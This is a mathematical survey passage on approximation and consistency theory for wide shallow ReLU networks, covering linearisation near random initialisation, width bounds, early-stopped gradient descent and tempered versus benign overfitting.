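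No estimator can achieve a better exponent over the whole class. This exponent is about 0.57 for $d = 10$, instead of 0.5, and falls back towards 0.5 as $d$ grows. The plug-in inequality then gives an excess classification risk of order $n^{-0.28}$ in ten dimensions, so even the optimal rate is only slightly faster than $n^{-1/4}$ unless the noise is favourable.

The convergence rate depends far more on the space of target functions than on the estimator. For targets that are only Lipschitz, the same kind of network also achieves the optimal rate if $M$ grows with $n$, but that rate is $n^{-2/(d+2)}$, or $n^{-1/6}$ for ten inputs.

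Yang and Zhou also replace the hard limit with a penalty proportional to $\sum_k |a_k|\,\|(w_k, b_k)\|$, and show that it has essentially the same solutions as weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of squared weights. Since $|a|\,\|w\| \le (a^2 + \|w\|^2)/2$, weight decay, scaled to match, is never smaller than this penalty. Multiplying a ReLU unit's inner weights by a positive number and dividing its outer weight by the same number leaves its output unchanged, so one can always make the two factors equal in size, which makes the penalties equal. With a properly chosen penalty strength, the solutions achieve the same optimal rates, but this result, like every theorem above, applies only to global minima.

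## Approximating any continuous function close to random initial weights

All the consistency theorems above assume that the learner finds the best-fitting network, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. Gradient descent instead starts from random weights and repeatedly moves them a short way in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. To prove that it reaches a good network, we need to know that one exists near the starting weights. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian proved that for every continuous function, a wide enough network has weights near the starting ones that approximate the function.

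### Why the good network has to be close

Suppose first that the loss $R(W)$ is a convex function of the weights $W$. If gradient descent takes very small steps from $W_0$ for a total time $t$, its average loss along the way is at most

$$R(V) + \frac{|V - W_0|^2}{2t}$$

for every fixed choice of weights $V$, where $|V - W_0|^2$ sums the squared differences over all weights. The algorithm therefore competes with any $V$ we like, and a distant $V$ only takes longer to match. A network's loss is not convex in its inner weights, but it is nearly convex close to the start, where the output is almost linear in the weights. So $V$ needs both a low loss and a short distance from $W_0$.

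The network in this argument is

$$N_W(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m s_j \max(0,\, w_j \cdot \tilde x), \qquad \tilde x = (x, 1).$$

Each weight $w_j = (a_j, b_j)$ combines the inner weights and the offset of one unit, so $w_j \cdot \tilde x = a_j \cdot x + b_j$. The outer signs $s_j = \pm 1$ are random and stay fixed. Each starting weight $w_j^0$ has $d + 1$ independent standard normal coordinates. The target accuracy is $\varepsilon$.

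The linearised network is the first-order expansion of $N_W$ in the weights around their starting values. For ReLU units it simplifies to

$$N^{\text{lin}}_W(x) = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m s_j\, (w_j \cdot \tilde x)\, \mathbf 1[w_j^0 \cdot \tilde x \ge 0].$$

The starting weights fix which units are active at each input, so the output is linear in the current weights, though not in $x$. The model is also called the neural tangent kernel, after the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs, which converges to a fixed function of those inputs as the width grows.

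For $\varepsilon = 1$ and weights at total distance at most $D$ from their initial values, Telgarsky shows that the network and its linearisation differ at a given input by at most order $D^{4/3}/m^{1/6}$ with high probability. The linearisation is wrong only for units that have switched on or off. Such a unit either started within some small distance $r$ of its switching point or moved by more than $r$. At most about $rm$ units started that close, and at most $D^2/r^2$ units moved that far. Choosing $r = D^{2/3}/m^{1/3}$ makes these two bounds equal, so at most about $(Dm)^{2/3}$ units switch. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $k$ switched units change the output by at most $D\sqrt{k/m}$, which gives the stated order.

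For $D = 1$ and a failure probability of 1%, the bound falls to 0.1 only at about 1.7 billion units. Smooth units follow their linearisation much more closely. If the second derivative of $\varphi$ never exceeds 1, the difference is at most $D^2/(2\sqrt m)$, which for $D = 1$ is 0.1 at 25 units. Telgarsky notes that in practice, training seems to violate the usual conditions for staying near the initial weights after just one or two steps. The linearised network is therefore at best a model of the earliest phase of training.

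### Transport mappings and random signs

A transport mapping $T$ assigns to every possible starting weight $w$ the value $T(w)$ that this weight takes in an infinite-width linearised network:

$$F(x) = E_w\big[(T(w) \cdot \tilde x)\, \mathbf 1[w \cdot \tilde x \ge 0]\big].$$

The expectation is over the Gaussian initial weights. Let $B$ be the largest length of $T(w)$. The definition does not require $T(w)$ to be close to $w$, but a finite sample of units can represent the same function with weights that stay close to their initial values.

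Let $s$ be a random sign, independent of $w$. Since $s$ has mean zero, adding a multiple of $s\,w$ to $T(w)$ leaves the expectation unchanged:

$$F(x) = E_{w,s}\big[(T(w) + s\,\varepsilon\sqrt m\, w) \cdot \tilde x\; \mathbf 1[w \cdot \tilde x \ge 0]\big].$$

Now replace the expectation by an average over $m$ draws and take out the factor $\varepsilon s_j/\sqrt m$. Because $s_j^2 = 1$, the average equals

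$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m s_j \Big(w_j + \frac{s_j T(w_j)}{\varepsilon\sqrt m}\Big) \cdot \tilde x\; \mathbf 1[w_j \cdot \tilde x \ge 0].$$

This is exactly a linearised network with starting weights $w_j$ and current weights $w_j + s_jT(w_j)/(\varepsilon\sqrt m)$. No weight moves by more than $B/(\varepsilon\sqrt m)$.

If $B = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, each unit's weight vector moves by at most 0.1 in a network with a million units and by at most 0.01 in one with 100 million. By comparison, a starting weight vector has length about 3.3 when there are ten inputs. The total distance $|V - W_0|$ over all units is at most $B/\varepsilon = 100$ at every width, so $|V - W_0|^2/(2t)$ stays bounded as the network widens.

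The error of the sample has two parts. The cross terms between $T(w)$ and $s\,w$ average to zero, so at any input in the unit ball the expected squared error is at most

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{2B^2}{m}.$$

The first term is the random output of the network at its starting weights, and adding units does not reduce it. The second is the usual sampling error. A width of about $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ therefore brings the root-mean-square error down to order $\varepsilon$. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian prove a version that holds with high probability, in which $\varepsilon$ is multiplied by a factor of order $\sqrt d$. They also show that the ReLU network with the same weights is about as accurate. In the example, on average at most 8% of the units switch at a given input when the width is one million, and at most 0.8% when it is 100 million.

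### A transport mapping from Barron's formula

It remains to find a mapping $T$ for a given function $f$. The exact threshold formula supplies one. If every wave starts at the edge of the unit ball, the formula reads

$$f(x) = c + \int\!\!\int_{|b| \le |a|} \mathbf 1[a \cdot x + b \ge 0]\; |\hat f(a)| \sin(b - \theta(a))\, db\, da,$$

where $c$ is a constant. The integral runs over all weights $(a, b)$ with equal emphasis, whereas the starting weights follow the Gaussian density $G(a, b)$. Multiplying and dividing by $G$ turns the integral into an expectation over starting weights. The constant fits in as well, because a random unit is active with probability $1/2$ at every input. The result is

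$$T(w) = (0, \dots, 0, q(w)), \qquad q(a, b) = 2c + \frac{|\hat f(a)| \sin(b - \theta(a))}{G(a, b)} \quad \text{for } |b| \le |a|,$$

with $q = 2c$ for all other weights. Since the last coordinate of $\tilde x$ is 1, $T(w) \cdot \tilde x = q(w)$. Only the offsets move, and the directions $a_j$ keep their random starting values. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian consider this a weakness, since the construction uses one of the $d + 1$ available coordinates.

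The more serious problem is the division by $G$. The factor $e^{(|a|^2 + b^2)/2}$ in $1/G$ can be as large as $e^{|a|^2}$. If $f$ contains waves of frequency 10, it needs units with $|a| = 10$, for which this factor can reach $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. For ten inputs, a Gaussian draw produces a vector $a$ that long only about once in $2 \times 10^{16}$ attempts, so the few such units would need enormous weights.

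Let $\delta$ be a distance over which $f$ changes by at most $\varepsilon$. Then $f$ can have important Fourier components at frequencies of about $1/\delta$, so $B$ can contain a factor $e^{1/\delta^2}$. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian estimate the resulting width as $1/\delta^{O(d/\delta)}$, and the factor $e^{1/\delta^2}$ grows even faster as $\delta$ shrinks. In both estimates, the exponent grows as the required accuracy increases.

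### Smoothing the target and rescaling the frequencies

The remedy is to approximate a slightly blurred copy of $f$. Set $f$ to zero outside the ball of radius $1 + \delta$, and replace its value at $x$ by the average of $f(x + \alpha z)$ over a standard normal vector $z$, where

$$\alpha = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt d + \sqrt{2\ln(2M/\varepsilon)}}$$

and $M$ is the largest absolute value of $f$. Points within $\delta$ of $x$ change the average by at most $\varepsilon$. Points further away have probability at most $\varepsilon/(2M)$ and contribute at most another $\varepsilon$. With $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.1$, $M = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the blur has width $\alpha \approx 0.018$.

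Blurring multiplies the Fourier transform by $e^{-\alpha^2|a|^2/2}$. This factor is itself Gaussian, but at the wrong scale. It allows frequencies of about $1/\alpha \approx 56$ in each coordinate, and the starting weights have coordinates of about 1. A threshold unit does not change when we multiply $a$ and $b$ by the same positive number, so we can rescale the frequencies freely. Substituting $a/\alpha$ for $a$ and $b/\alpha$ for $b$ turns the damping factor into $e^{-|a|^2/2}$, which cancels the same factor in $G$:

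$$q(a, b) = 2c + \Big(\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{\alpha}\Big)^{d+1} |\hat f(a/\alpha)|\; e^{b^2/2}\, \sin\big(b/\alpha - \theta(a/\alpha)\big).$$

Only $e^{b^2/2}$ can still grow without limit. It appears because the Fourier formula spreads the offsets evenly between $-|a|$ and $|a|$, while large Gaussian offsets are rare. To control it, the proof drops all weights with $|a| > r$, with $r$ just large enough to keep the resulting error below $\varepsilon$. The bound on $e^{r^2/2}$ then contributes a factor of $(1/\alpha)^{4(d+1)}$, in addition to the $(1/\alpha)^{d+1}$ already in the formula. Since $\alpha$ is roughly $\delta/\sqrt d$, the largest value $B$ is of order $(\sqrt d/\delta)^{5(d+1)}$, times smaller factors. The width $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ becomes, up to logarithms and powers of $M$,

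$$\frac{d^{\,5d+9}}{\varepsilon^{10}\,\delta^{10(d+1)}},$$

or $1/\delta^{10d}$ for short.

### The price of covering every continuous function

With $d = 10$ and $\delta = \varepsilon = 0.1$, the full formula gives a width of $10^{179}$ units. Barron's improved bound guarantees the same accuracy with 900 units on the unit ball for a function with Barron constant 3. A width of $10^{179}$ is impossible in practice, but the theorem applies to functions that Barron's theorem does not cover. For example, the ReLU unit $\max(0, x_1)$ has an infinite Barron constant but changes by at most $\varepsilon$ over a distance $\varepsilon$. A consistency proof for arbitrary distributions needs this generality, and it can let the width grow as large as necessary.

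Telgarsky gives a shorter proof that wide linearised networks can approximate every continuous function on a part of the sphere. The proof is to check that a power series for the kernel has only positive coefficients, then apply a general theorem about kernels. This does not show how wide the network needs to be.

Ordinary networks, whose weights may lie far from a random start, need far fewer units. The blurred function has a finite Barron constant, of order at most $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt d/\delta)^{d+1}$. Ji, Telgarsky and Xian sample units directly from its Fourier formula, and the width is the square of that constant divided by $\varepsilon^2$, which is $d^{d+2}/(\varepsilon^2\delta^{2d+2})$ up to logarithms. This is $1/\delta^{2d}$ for short, and $10^{36}$ in the example. Dmitry Yarotsky and Bach had earlier shown that, for some functions, any network with one hidden layer needs a width of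 at least about $1/\delta^{d/2}$. Yarotsky also proved a lower bound of $1/\delta^d$ for methods whose weights vary continuously with the target function. It remained open whether linearisation requires the increase in the exponent from $2d$ to $10d$ or whether the proof was loose.

### Is the gap real?

*Optimal rates of approximation by shallow ReLU$^k$ neural networks* (Yang and Zhou, 2023) settles the exponent for ordinary networks. For functions on the unit ball whose values and slopes never exceed 1, so that $\delta = \varepsilon$, it proves that ReLU networks of width $m$ reach a maximum error of order $m^{-1/d}$, and that no better rate is possible apart from logarithmic factors. For a fixed number of inputs, the necessary width is therefore about $1/\delta^d$.

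Their proof contains a better transport mapping than the one from the Fourier formula, although it does not deal with linearised networks. To approximate a function in this class, they build an infinite-width network whose units have uniformly distributed directions $v = w/|w|$ and outer weights $\phi(v)$. For threshold units, the mean square of $\phi$ is of order $1/\delta^{d-1}$. Gaussian starting weights also have uniformly distributed directions, and a threshold unit depends only on its direction, so $T(w) = (0, \dots, 0, \phi(w/|w|))$ is a valid mapping. The mean square of $\phi$ can replace $2B^2$ in the sampling error, so a linearised network of width about $1/\delta^{d+1}$ reaches an error of order $\delta$. Most of the exponent $10d$ therefore came from bounding the mapping by its largest value, which it attains only at rare starting weights. At the smaller width, however, a typical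 weight moves by a distance of order 1, so the ReLU network need not stay close to its linearisation.

*On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (Hsu, Sanford and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose inner weights are fixed at random values while the outer weights are free. Inputs are uniform on the cube $[-1,1]^d$. Let $Q_k$ be the number of points with integer coordinates within distance $k$ of the origin. Some function with the given $\delta$ requires at least $\frac14 Q_{1/(18\delta)}$ units, and a constant multiple of $(d^2/\delta^6)\, Q_{2/\delta}^2$ units is enough for every such function.

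The lower bound comes from counting dimensions, as Barron's did for functions fixed in advance. A linearised network of width $m$ is a combination of $m(d+1)$ fixed functions, so the same argument gives a lower bound on its width that is $d+1$ times smaller. For fixed $d$, $Q_k$ grows like $k^d$, and the linearised network needs a width between about $1/\delta^d$ and $1/\delta^{d+1}$. Over the whole class of functions with bounded slope, linearisation thus increases the required width by at most a factor of about $1/\delta$.

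The table leaves out constants and separate factors of $d$ and $\varepsilon$, and takes the constant in $O(d/\delta)$ as 1.

| Upper bound on the width | Formula | $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.1$ | $d = 10$, $\delta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised, dividing by the density | $1/\delta^{d/\delta}$ | $10^{100}$ | $10^{2000}$ |
| Linearised, after smoothing | $1/\delta^{10d}$ | $10^{100}$ | $10^{200}$ |
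| Linearised, with the mapping $\phi$ | $1/\delta^{d+1}$ | $10^{11}$ | $10^{22}$ |
| Ordinary, from the Fourier formula | $1/\delta^{2d}$ | $10^{20}$ | $10^{40}$ |
| Ordinary, Yang and Zhou | $1/\delta^d$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{20}$ |

The lower bound is much smaller at these values. At $\delta = 0.1$ it is trivial, because the only integer point within distance $0.56$ of the origin is the origin. At $\delta = 0.01$ there are about 70 million points, which implies at least 17 million frozen ReLU units, or about 1.5 million units in a linearised network. For fixed $\delta$ and uniform inputs, the widths in Hsu and colleagues are polynomial in $d$, though the power increases as $\delta$ shrinks.

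For particular functions, on the other hand, the gap is real and can be enormous. Hsu and colleagues give an explicit case, which for 50 inputs, slope at most 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is

$$f(x) = 0.057\, \sin\big(\pi(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_{25})\big).$$

About $3 \times 10^{13}$ frozen ReLU units are necessary for a root-mean-square error of 0.01, and the dimension count gives about $6 \times 10^{11}$ for a linearised network. An ordinary ReLU network needs only about 135 units, because $f$ varies along a single direction and all the units can point that way, whereas a linearised network keeps its initial directions. The two models are thus nearly equal on the hardest functions with bounded slope, where both need exponentially many units, but very different on simple functions that depend on a few directions.

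These results show only that accurate networks exist. It is harder to bound the error of a network found by training, and the known rates are much slower. Welper (2023), in *Approximation Results for Gradient Descent trained Neural Networks*, analyses gradient descent with infinitely small steps on the average squared error over the whole sphere. The targets have less than half a derivative in the Sobolev sense, which measures fractional smoothness by average squares. For ten inputs and nearly half a derivative, the error of a network of width $m$ falls at best like $m^{-0.009}$, given the known kernel decay for ReLU units. Classical methods with $m$ parameters would reach $m^{-0.05}$. Halving the error would take about a million times as many parameters at the classical rate and more than $10^{33}$ times the width at Welper's.

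Welper's theorem also requires smoother units than ReLU, and for these he assumes a lower bound on the kernel's eigenvalues that he checks only numerically. The eigenvalues show how easily the linearised network can represent waves of increasing frequency. For ReLU units they decay like a power of the frequency. *Learning Lipschitz Functions by GD-trained Shallow Overparameterized ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) cites a result that they decay exponentially for any fixed smooth unit with bounded derivatives, which makes high frequencies extremely hard to represent. Networks with smooth units follow their linearisation more closely, but the linearised network approximates functions less well. Welper stresses that his rates are only upper bounds. In preliminary experiments with one input, trained networks did better than the theory guarantees but still worse than classical approximation theory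 suggests.

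## Early-stopped gradient descent reaches the Bayes risk

For any continuous function, some weights close to gradient descent's random starting point give a network that approximates it. Ji and colleagues used this fact to prove consistency for a network trained by gradient descent. Their theorem covers every distribution with bounded inputs, however noisy the labels. The running time is polynomial in the sample size, whereas the exact minimisation of Farago and Lugosi takes time exponential in $md$. However, the proof requires networks far too wide to build and training that stops after a few steps.

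### The algorithm and its benchmark

The network is the ReLU network from the previous section, with its fixed random signs and standard normal starting weights. The factor in front of the sum is now $\rho/\sqrt m$, where the temperature $\rho$ is a parameter no longer tied to the target accuracy. The inputs lie in the unit ball, and $\tilde x$ is now $(x, 1)/\sqrt 2$, so its length is also at most 1. Gradient descent on the average logistic loss over the $n$ examples adjusts only the inner weights.

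The step size $4/\rho^2$ can be very large, but one step changes the linearised output at any input by at most 4, because the gradients of the output and the loss both have length at most $\rho$.

After $t$ steps, the algorithm returns the iterate with the lowest training loss. One version considers only iterates within a chosen distance of the initial weights. Limiting the number of steps or the distance counts as early stopping, and neither limit needs a validation set.

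The proof compares the trained network with a reference model, an infinite-width linearised network $F$ given by a transport mapping $T$ as in the previous section. We write $B$ for the largest of 4, $\rho$ and the maximum length of $T(w)$. The reference model does not depend on the training sample, so its accuracy cannot come from memorising the sample. The same $F$ is the benchmark for networks of every size, because its definition does not involve the trained network's width.

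### The bound

Write $R$ for the logistic risk, $R^*$ for its Bayes value, $\widehat W$ for the weights that the algorithm returns, and $p_F$ for the probabilities that $F$ predicts. With probability at least $1 - 25\delta$,

$$\begin{aligned} R(\widehat W) - R^* \;\le\;\; & \underbrace{E\,\mathrm{KL}(\eta, p_F)}_{\text{reference model}} + \underbrace{(e^{\tau_1 + \tau_0} - 1)\, R(F)}_{\text{linearisation and sampling}} \\ & + \underbrace{e^{\tau_1}\frac{B^2}{8t}}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{e^{\tau_1}(\rho D + B)\,\tau_n}_{\text{generalisation}}. \end{aligned}$$

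The first term is the excess logistic risk of $F$. The bound holds for every reference model $F$, so it holds for the one that best balances accuracy against a small $B$.

The second term is the cost of replacing $F$ by a network of width $m$. The number $\tau_0$ measures the error of sampling $m$ units, and $\tau_1$ measures how far the network can depart from its linearisation when its weights have moved a distance of at most $D$. Up to constants and logarithms,

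$$\tau_1 \approx \frac{\rho D^{4/3}\sqrt d}{m^{1/6}}, \qquad \tau_0 \approx \rho d + \frac{B\sqrt d}{m^{1/4}}.$$

The theorem requires $\tau_1 \le 2$. The $\rho d$ part of $\tau_0$, which does not shrink with the width, comes from the network's random output before training. This noise matters most where $\eta$ is near $1/2$ and the ideal output is near zero, and a small temperature suppresses it.

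The optimisation term is inversely proportional to the number of steps. The generalisation term contains $\tau_n$, of order $d^{3/2}/\sqrt n$, and the distance $D$ that the weights may have travelled. Without a preset radius, $\rho D$ is of order $B + \sqrt t$. Longer training therefore lowers the optimisation term but raises the generalisation term.

The linearisation and sampling errors multiply the risk $R(F)$ instead of adding to it because of a property of the logistic loss. If two functions differ by at most $\tau$ at every input, their logistic risks differ by a factor of at most $e^\tau$. The loss is $\ln(1 + u)$, where $u = e^z$ and $z$ is minus the label times the output. Its derivative in $z$ is $u/(1 + u)$, which is never more than $\ln(1 + u)$, so the logarithm of the loss has slope at most 1. If $F$ has risk 0.01 and $\tau_1 + \tau_0 = 0.5$, the errors add 0.0065 to the bound,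 compared with 0.5 if they were additive.

This is why easy problems need much narrower networks. Ji and colleagues work out the width in three cases, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on $d$. In each case, the sample size is at least $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the target excess risk is of order $\varepsilon$.

| Situation | Temperature | Width | Width for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
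| Some $F$ has total risk at most $\varepsilon$ | 1 | $B^8$ | $B^8$ |
| Noisy labels, good radius known | $m^{-1/8}$ | $1/\varepsilon^8$ | $10^8$ |
| Noisy labels, no radius | $m^{-1/8}$ | $1/\varepsilon^{40/3}$ | $2 \times 10^{13}$ |

The exponents follow from the formulas for $\tau_1$ and $\tau_0$. With a known radius, $D = B/\rho$, so $\tau_1$ is of order $(m\rho^2)^{-1/6}$ for fixed $B$. Lowering $\rho$ reduces the initial noise but makes the weights travel further, which increases $\tau_1$. The two errors are equal at $\rho = m^{-1/8}$, where both are about $m^{-1/8}$. Without a known radius, $D$ grows like $\sqrt t/\rho$, and $\tau_1$ becomes $t^{2/3} m^{-1/8}$. Since $t$ is about $1/\varepsilon$, reducing $\tau_1$ to $\varepsilon$ requires $m = \varepsilon^{-40/3}$.

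### How the proof runs

For a given tolerance, the proof first uses Lusin's theorem to replace the log-odds with a continuous function, then uses Barron's formula to obtain a reference model $F$ with finite $B$ and logistic risk close to the Bayes value. The random-sign construction from the previous section then copies $F$ to finite width. The copy $Z$ lies within $B/\rho$ of the starting weights $W_0$ at every width.

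It remains to show that gradient descent does about as well as $Z$. Let $\widehat R_i(V)$ be the training loss at weights $V$ of the model linearised around the iterate $W_i$. This loss is convex in $V$, and at $V = W_i$ it equals the network's own training loss, because doubling a ReLU unit's weights doubles its output. Expanding the squared distance to $Z$ at each step of size $\gamma \le 4/\rho^2$ and adding up gives

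$$|W_t - Z|^2 + 2\gamma\sum_{i<t} \widehat R_i(W_{i+1}) \;\le\; |W_0 - Z|^2 + 2\gamma\sum_{i<t} \widehat R_i(Z).$$

The inequality holds no matter how many units switch on or off during training. Some classical treatments drop the first term, $|W_t - Z|^2$, but here it is used to control the distance between $W_t$ and $Z$.

Suppose $T$ is the first step at which the weights are more than twice as far from $W_0$ as $Z$ is. By the triangle inequality, $W_T$ is then further from $Z$ than $W_0$ is, so we can drop the distance terms and compare only the losses. Apart from factors for the change in linearisation, the average training loss up to step $T$ is at most that of $Z$, so some iterate before $T$ was already as good as $Z$. If no such step occurs, the weights stay within $2B/\rho$ of $W_0$ for the whole run. The usual argument then gives an error of $|W_0 - Z|^2/(2\gamma t)$, which for the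 largest allowed step size is the $B^2/(8t)$ term in the theorem.

The algorithm might still return a later iterate that has drifted further and fits the sample better. The same inequality limits this drift to order $\sqrt t/\rho$, which is where $D$ comes from.

The last step bounds the risk on new inputs using the training loss. A direct bound for networks would typically contain a factor like $|W - W_0|\sqrt m$, which is too large to be useful at these widths. So the proof replaces the trained network by its linearisation around $W_0$, applies a bound for linear predictors, and converts the result back to the network. For the linear class, the average correlation with random signs is at most $\rho D/\sqrt n$, which contains no power of $m$.

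Converting back requires the linearisation to be accurate on the whole unit ball, since new inputs can fall anywhere in it. Earlier analyses typically controlled the linearisation error only at the training inputs. Ji and colleagues lay a grid over the ball, control the error at every grid point, and show that few units can change state between a grid point and nearby points. The number of grid points is exponential in $d$, but only its logarithm enters the bounds, which accounts for the powers of $d$ in $\tau_1$, $\tau_0$ and $\tau_n$.

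### Consistency

For the consistency result, no radius is set, and everything depends on the sample size and one free parameter $\xi$ between 0 and 1:

$$m = n^{\frac{40}{3}(1 - \xi)}, \qquad \rho = m^{-1/8}, \qquad t = \frac{n^{1 - \xi}}{8}.$$

As $n$ grows, the logistic and classification risks converge to their Bayes values with probability one, and the predicted probabilities converge to $\eta$ in $L^2(\mu)$.

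The order of the choices makes the proof short. Fix $\varepsilon$, then fix a reference model with excess logistic risk at most $\varepsilon/2$. Its $B$ may be astronomically large, but it is now a constant. The other terms tend to zero at these rates, up to logarithms:

| Source of error | Order | $\xi = 1/2$ | $\xi = 2/3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearisation | $n^{-(1-\xi)}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |
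| Sampling | $n^{-5(1-\xi)/3}$ | $n^{-5/6}$ | $n^{-5/9}$ |
| Optimisation | $n^{-(1-\xi)}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |
| Generalisation | $n^{-\xi/2}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ |

When the sample size $n$ is large enough, the excess risk is below $\varepsilon$ except with probability of order $1/n^2$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the excess risk converges to zero with probability one.

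For a general distribution the proof gives no rate, since a smaller $\varepsilon$ may require a much larger $B$. If the log-odds equal a reference model with finite $B$, the first term vanishes, and choosing $\xi = 2/3$ gives an excess logistic risk of order $n^{-1/3}$ and an excess classification risk of order $n^{-1/6}$. If a good radius is known, these improve to $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/4}$ at a width of about $n^4$. Empirical risk minimisation also achieves the exponent $1/4$ under Barron's condition, which covers a much larger set of distributions.

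The schedules are extreme at any realistic sample size. For $n = 1{,}000$ and $\xi = 1/2$, the network has $10^{20}$ units and trains for about 4 steps. Changing $\xi$ does not help much, because the two schedules together imply $m = (8t)^{40/3}$. One step requires $2^{40}$ units, about a trillion, and ten steps require more than $10^{25}$.

The theorem also guarantees nothing at this sample size. Since $B$ is at least 4, the optimisation term after 4 steps is at least 0.5, while a network that always outputs zero has logistic risk $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The generalisation term is far worse. With its constants restored, and with the extra coordinate of $\tilde x$ counted as an input,

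$$\tau_n = \frac{80\,\big(d \ln(e m^2 d^3/\delta)\big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}.$$

For ten inputs and $\delta = 1/n^2$, this is about 110,000 at $n = 1{,}000$, and it falls below 0.1 only at about $2 \times 10^{17}$ examples. Nothing suggests that real networks need that many examples. The constants come from a proof that covers every distribution and every point of the ball at once.

### A check on handwritten digits

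To check whether good reference models with moderate $B$ exist for real data, Ji and colleagues froze the initial features of a very wide network, which approximates the infinite-width model, and trained the resulting linear predictor on pairs of handwritten MNIST digits. They stopped each run when the size of the weights divided by $\sqrt n$ reached about $1/2$. The test error was about 0.01 on an easy pair, 1 against 5, and about 0.08 on a hard pair, 3 against 5.

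With $1/2$ as the generalisation term, the sum is 0.51 or 0.58, below the 0.69 of a network that always outputs zero. The estimate also does not grow with the width, but it leaves out the factor $80\,(d \ln(\cdot))^{3/2}$, which exceeds 100 million for images with 784 pixels. The check therefore supports the existence of good reference models and the $B/\sqrt n$ scaling, but not the theorem's bound as stated. Each pair has about 12,000 training images, so if the runs used all of them, $B$ was about 55. Even the favourable width $B^8$ would then be about $8 \times 10^{13}$.

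### Fitting every label in one dimension

The theorem shows that early stopping is enough to reach the Bayes risk, but it does not cover training that continues until the network fits every label. For a single input variable, Ji and colleagues prove that a broad class of classifiers that fit every label is inconsistent. The class contains every function whose sign matches the label at each training point and stays the same between neighbouring points with the same label. Suppose the inputs have a continuous density on an interval, and $\eta$ is continuous and takes some value other than 0, $1/2$ and 1. Then there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, at every sample size above a fixed threshold, with high probability every function in the class has excess risk at least $c$.

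This happens because neighbouring points are sometimes both mislabelled. Let the inputs be uniform on an interval with $\eta = 0.8$ throughout. Two neighbours both carry the unlikely label with probability $0.2^2 = 0.04$, so a classifier in this class is wrong on about 4% of the interval. A wrong prediction raises the error probability at that point from 0.2 to 0.8, so the excess risk is at least about $0.04 \times 0.6 = 0.024$ however large the sample. Gaps between neighbours with different labels can only add to this. The rule that copies the nearest label has an excess risk of 0.12 here, while a majority vote among about $\ln n$ neighbours is consistent because the correct labels outvote isolated errors.

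*From Tempered to Benign Overfitting in ReLU Neural Networks* (Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir, 2023) largely settles whether gradient descent produces functions of this kind for one-dimensional inputs. The inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the correct label is always $+1$, and each training label flips with probability $p < 1/2$. The paper uses a known result for the logistic loss. Once gradient descent with tiny steps fits all labels, the weights grow without limit, and their direction converges to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the size of the weights while fitting every example with a fixed margin.

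They proved that every such network misclassifies a fraction of inputs between $c\,p^5$ and $C\sqrt p$, up to terms that vanish as $n$ grows. The fifth power arises because a run of five flipped labels must contain at least one gap where the network is negative throughout. For networks at a true local minimum, the fraction is proportional to $p$. Neither result depends on the width, as long as the network can fit the data. The risk therefore stays above the Bayes risk by a fixed amount, which is called tempered overfitting.

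### When fitting every label does no harm

Kornowski and colleagues keep the same labels but draw the inputs uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere. If $d$ exceeds a constant times $n^2$, up to logarithms, and $p$ is below a constant, then networks that nearly solve the minimum-weight problem have an error that falls exponentially in $d$, even though they fit every flipped label. This is called benign overfitting. Independent points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost perpendicular, so the network can change its output at one flipped example without affecting other inputs, and its offsets keep the output positive everywhere else. The offsets are essential, because a two-unit network without them errs on at least half of the sphere if it fits even one negative label.

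In their experiments with 1,000 hidden units and 500 or 2,000 examples, the transition between the two regimes was gradual as $d$ grew relative to $n$. Changing the width from 50 to 3,000 units made almost no difference. Benign overfitting appeared well below $d = n^2$, but for $p$ close to $1/2$ the errors persisted at every dimension they tried.

These results are compatible with the one-dimensional ones and with the need for regularisation in a consistency theorem. Universal consistency concerns a fixed distribution, with $d$ fixed, as $n$ tends to infinity, whereas benign overfitting here requires $d$ to grow faster than $n$. In an earlier ten-dimensional experiment with up to 360,000 examples, Mallinar and co-authors found a test error almost proportional to the noise. The high-dimensional theorem also assumes that the correct label is the same for every input, so the network has no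 boundary to learn.

For other fixed dimensions the theory is incomplete. *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024) proves tempered overfitting without assuming very high or very low dimension, but only for deep threshold networks that are either the smallest that fit the data or drawn at random from those that fit. Neither kind of network describes the output of gradient descent. *Noisy Interpolation Learning with Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks* (2023) studies regression with one input and shows that when networks fit noisy values exactly, overfitting can be tempered or catastrophic, depending on the loss used to measure it.

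### Stopping early in logistic regression

Recent work on linear models compares stopping early with continuing more sharply. Logistic regression fits a single weight vector $w$ to the inputs, like a linearised network with fixed features. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies Gaussian inputs in at least $n$ dimensions, with labels that follow a true logistic model. The labels are noisy, but some $w$ fits all of them, and gradient descent eventually finds it.

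With a suitable stopping time, the excess logistic risk tends to zero for every problem of this type. The proof uses the same kind of inequality as above but keeps the distance term. Without stopping, the logistic risk tends to infinity. The weights keep growing, so the predicted probabilities approach 0 and 1, and the loss on every misclassified new input keeps increasing. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities also stays above a positive constant.

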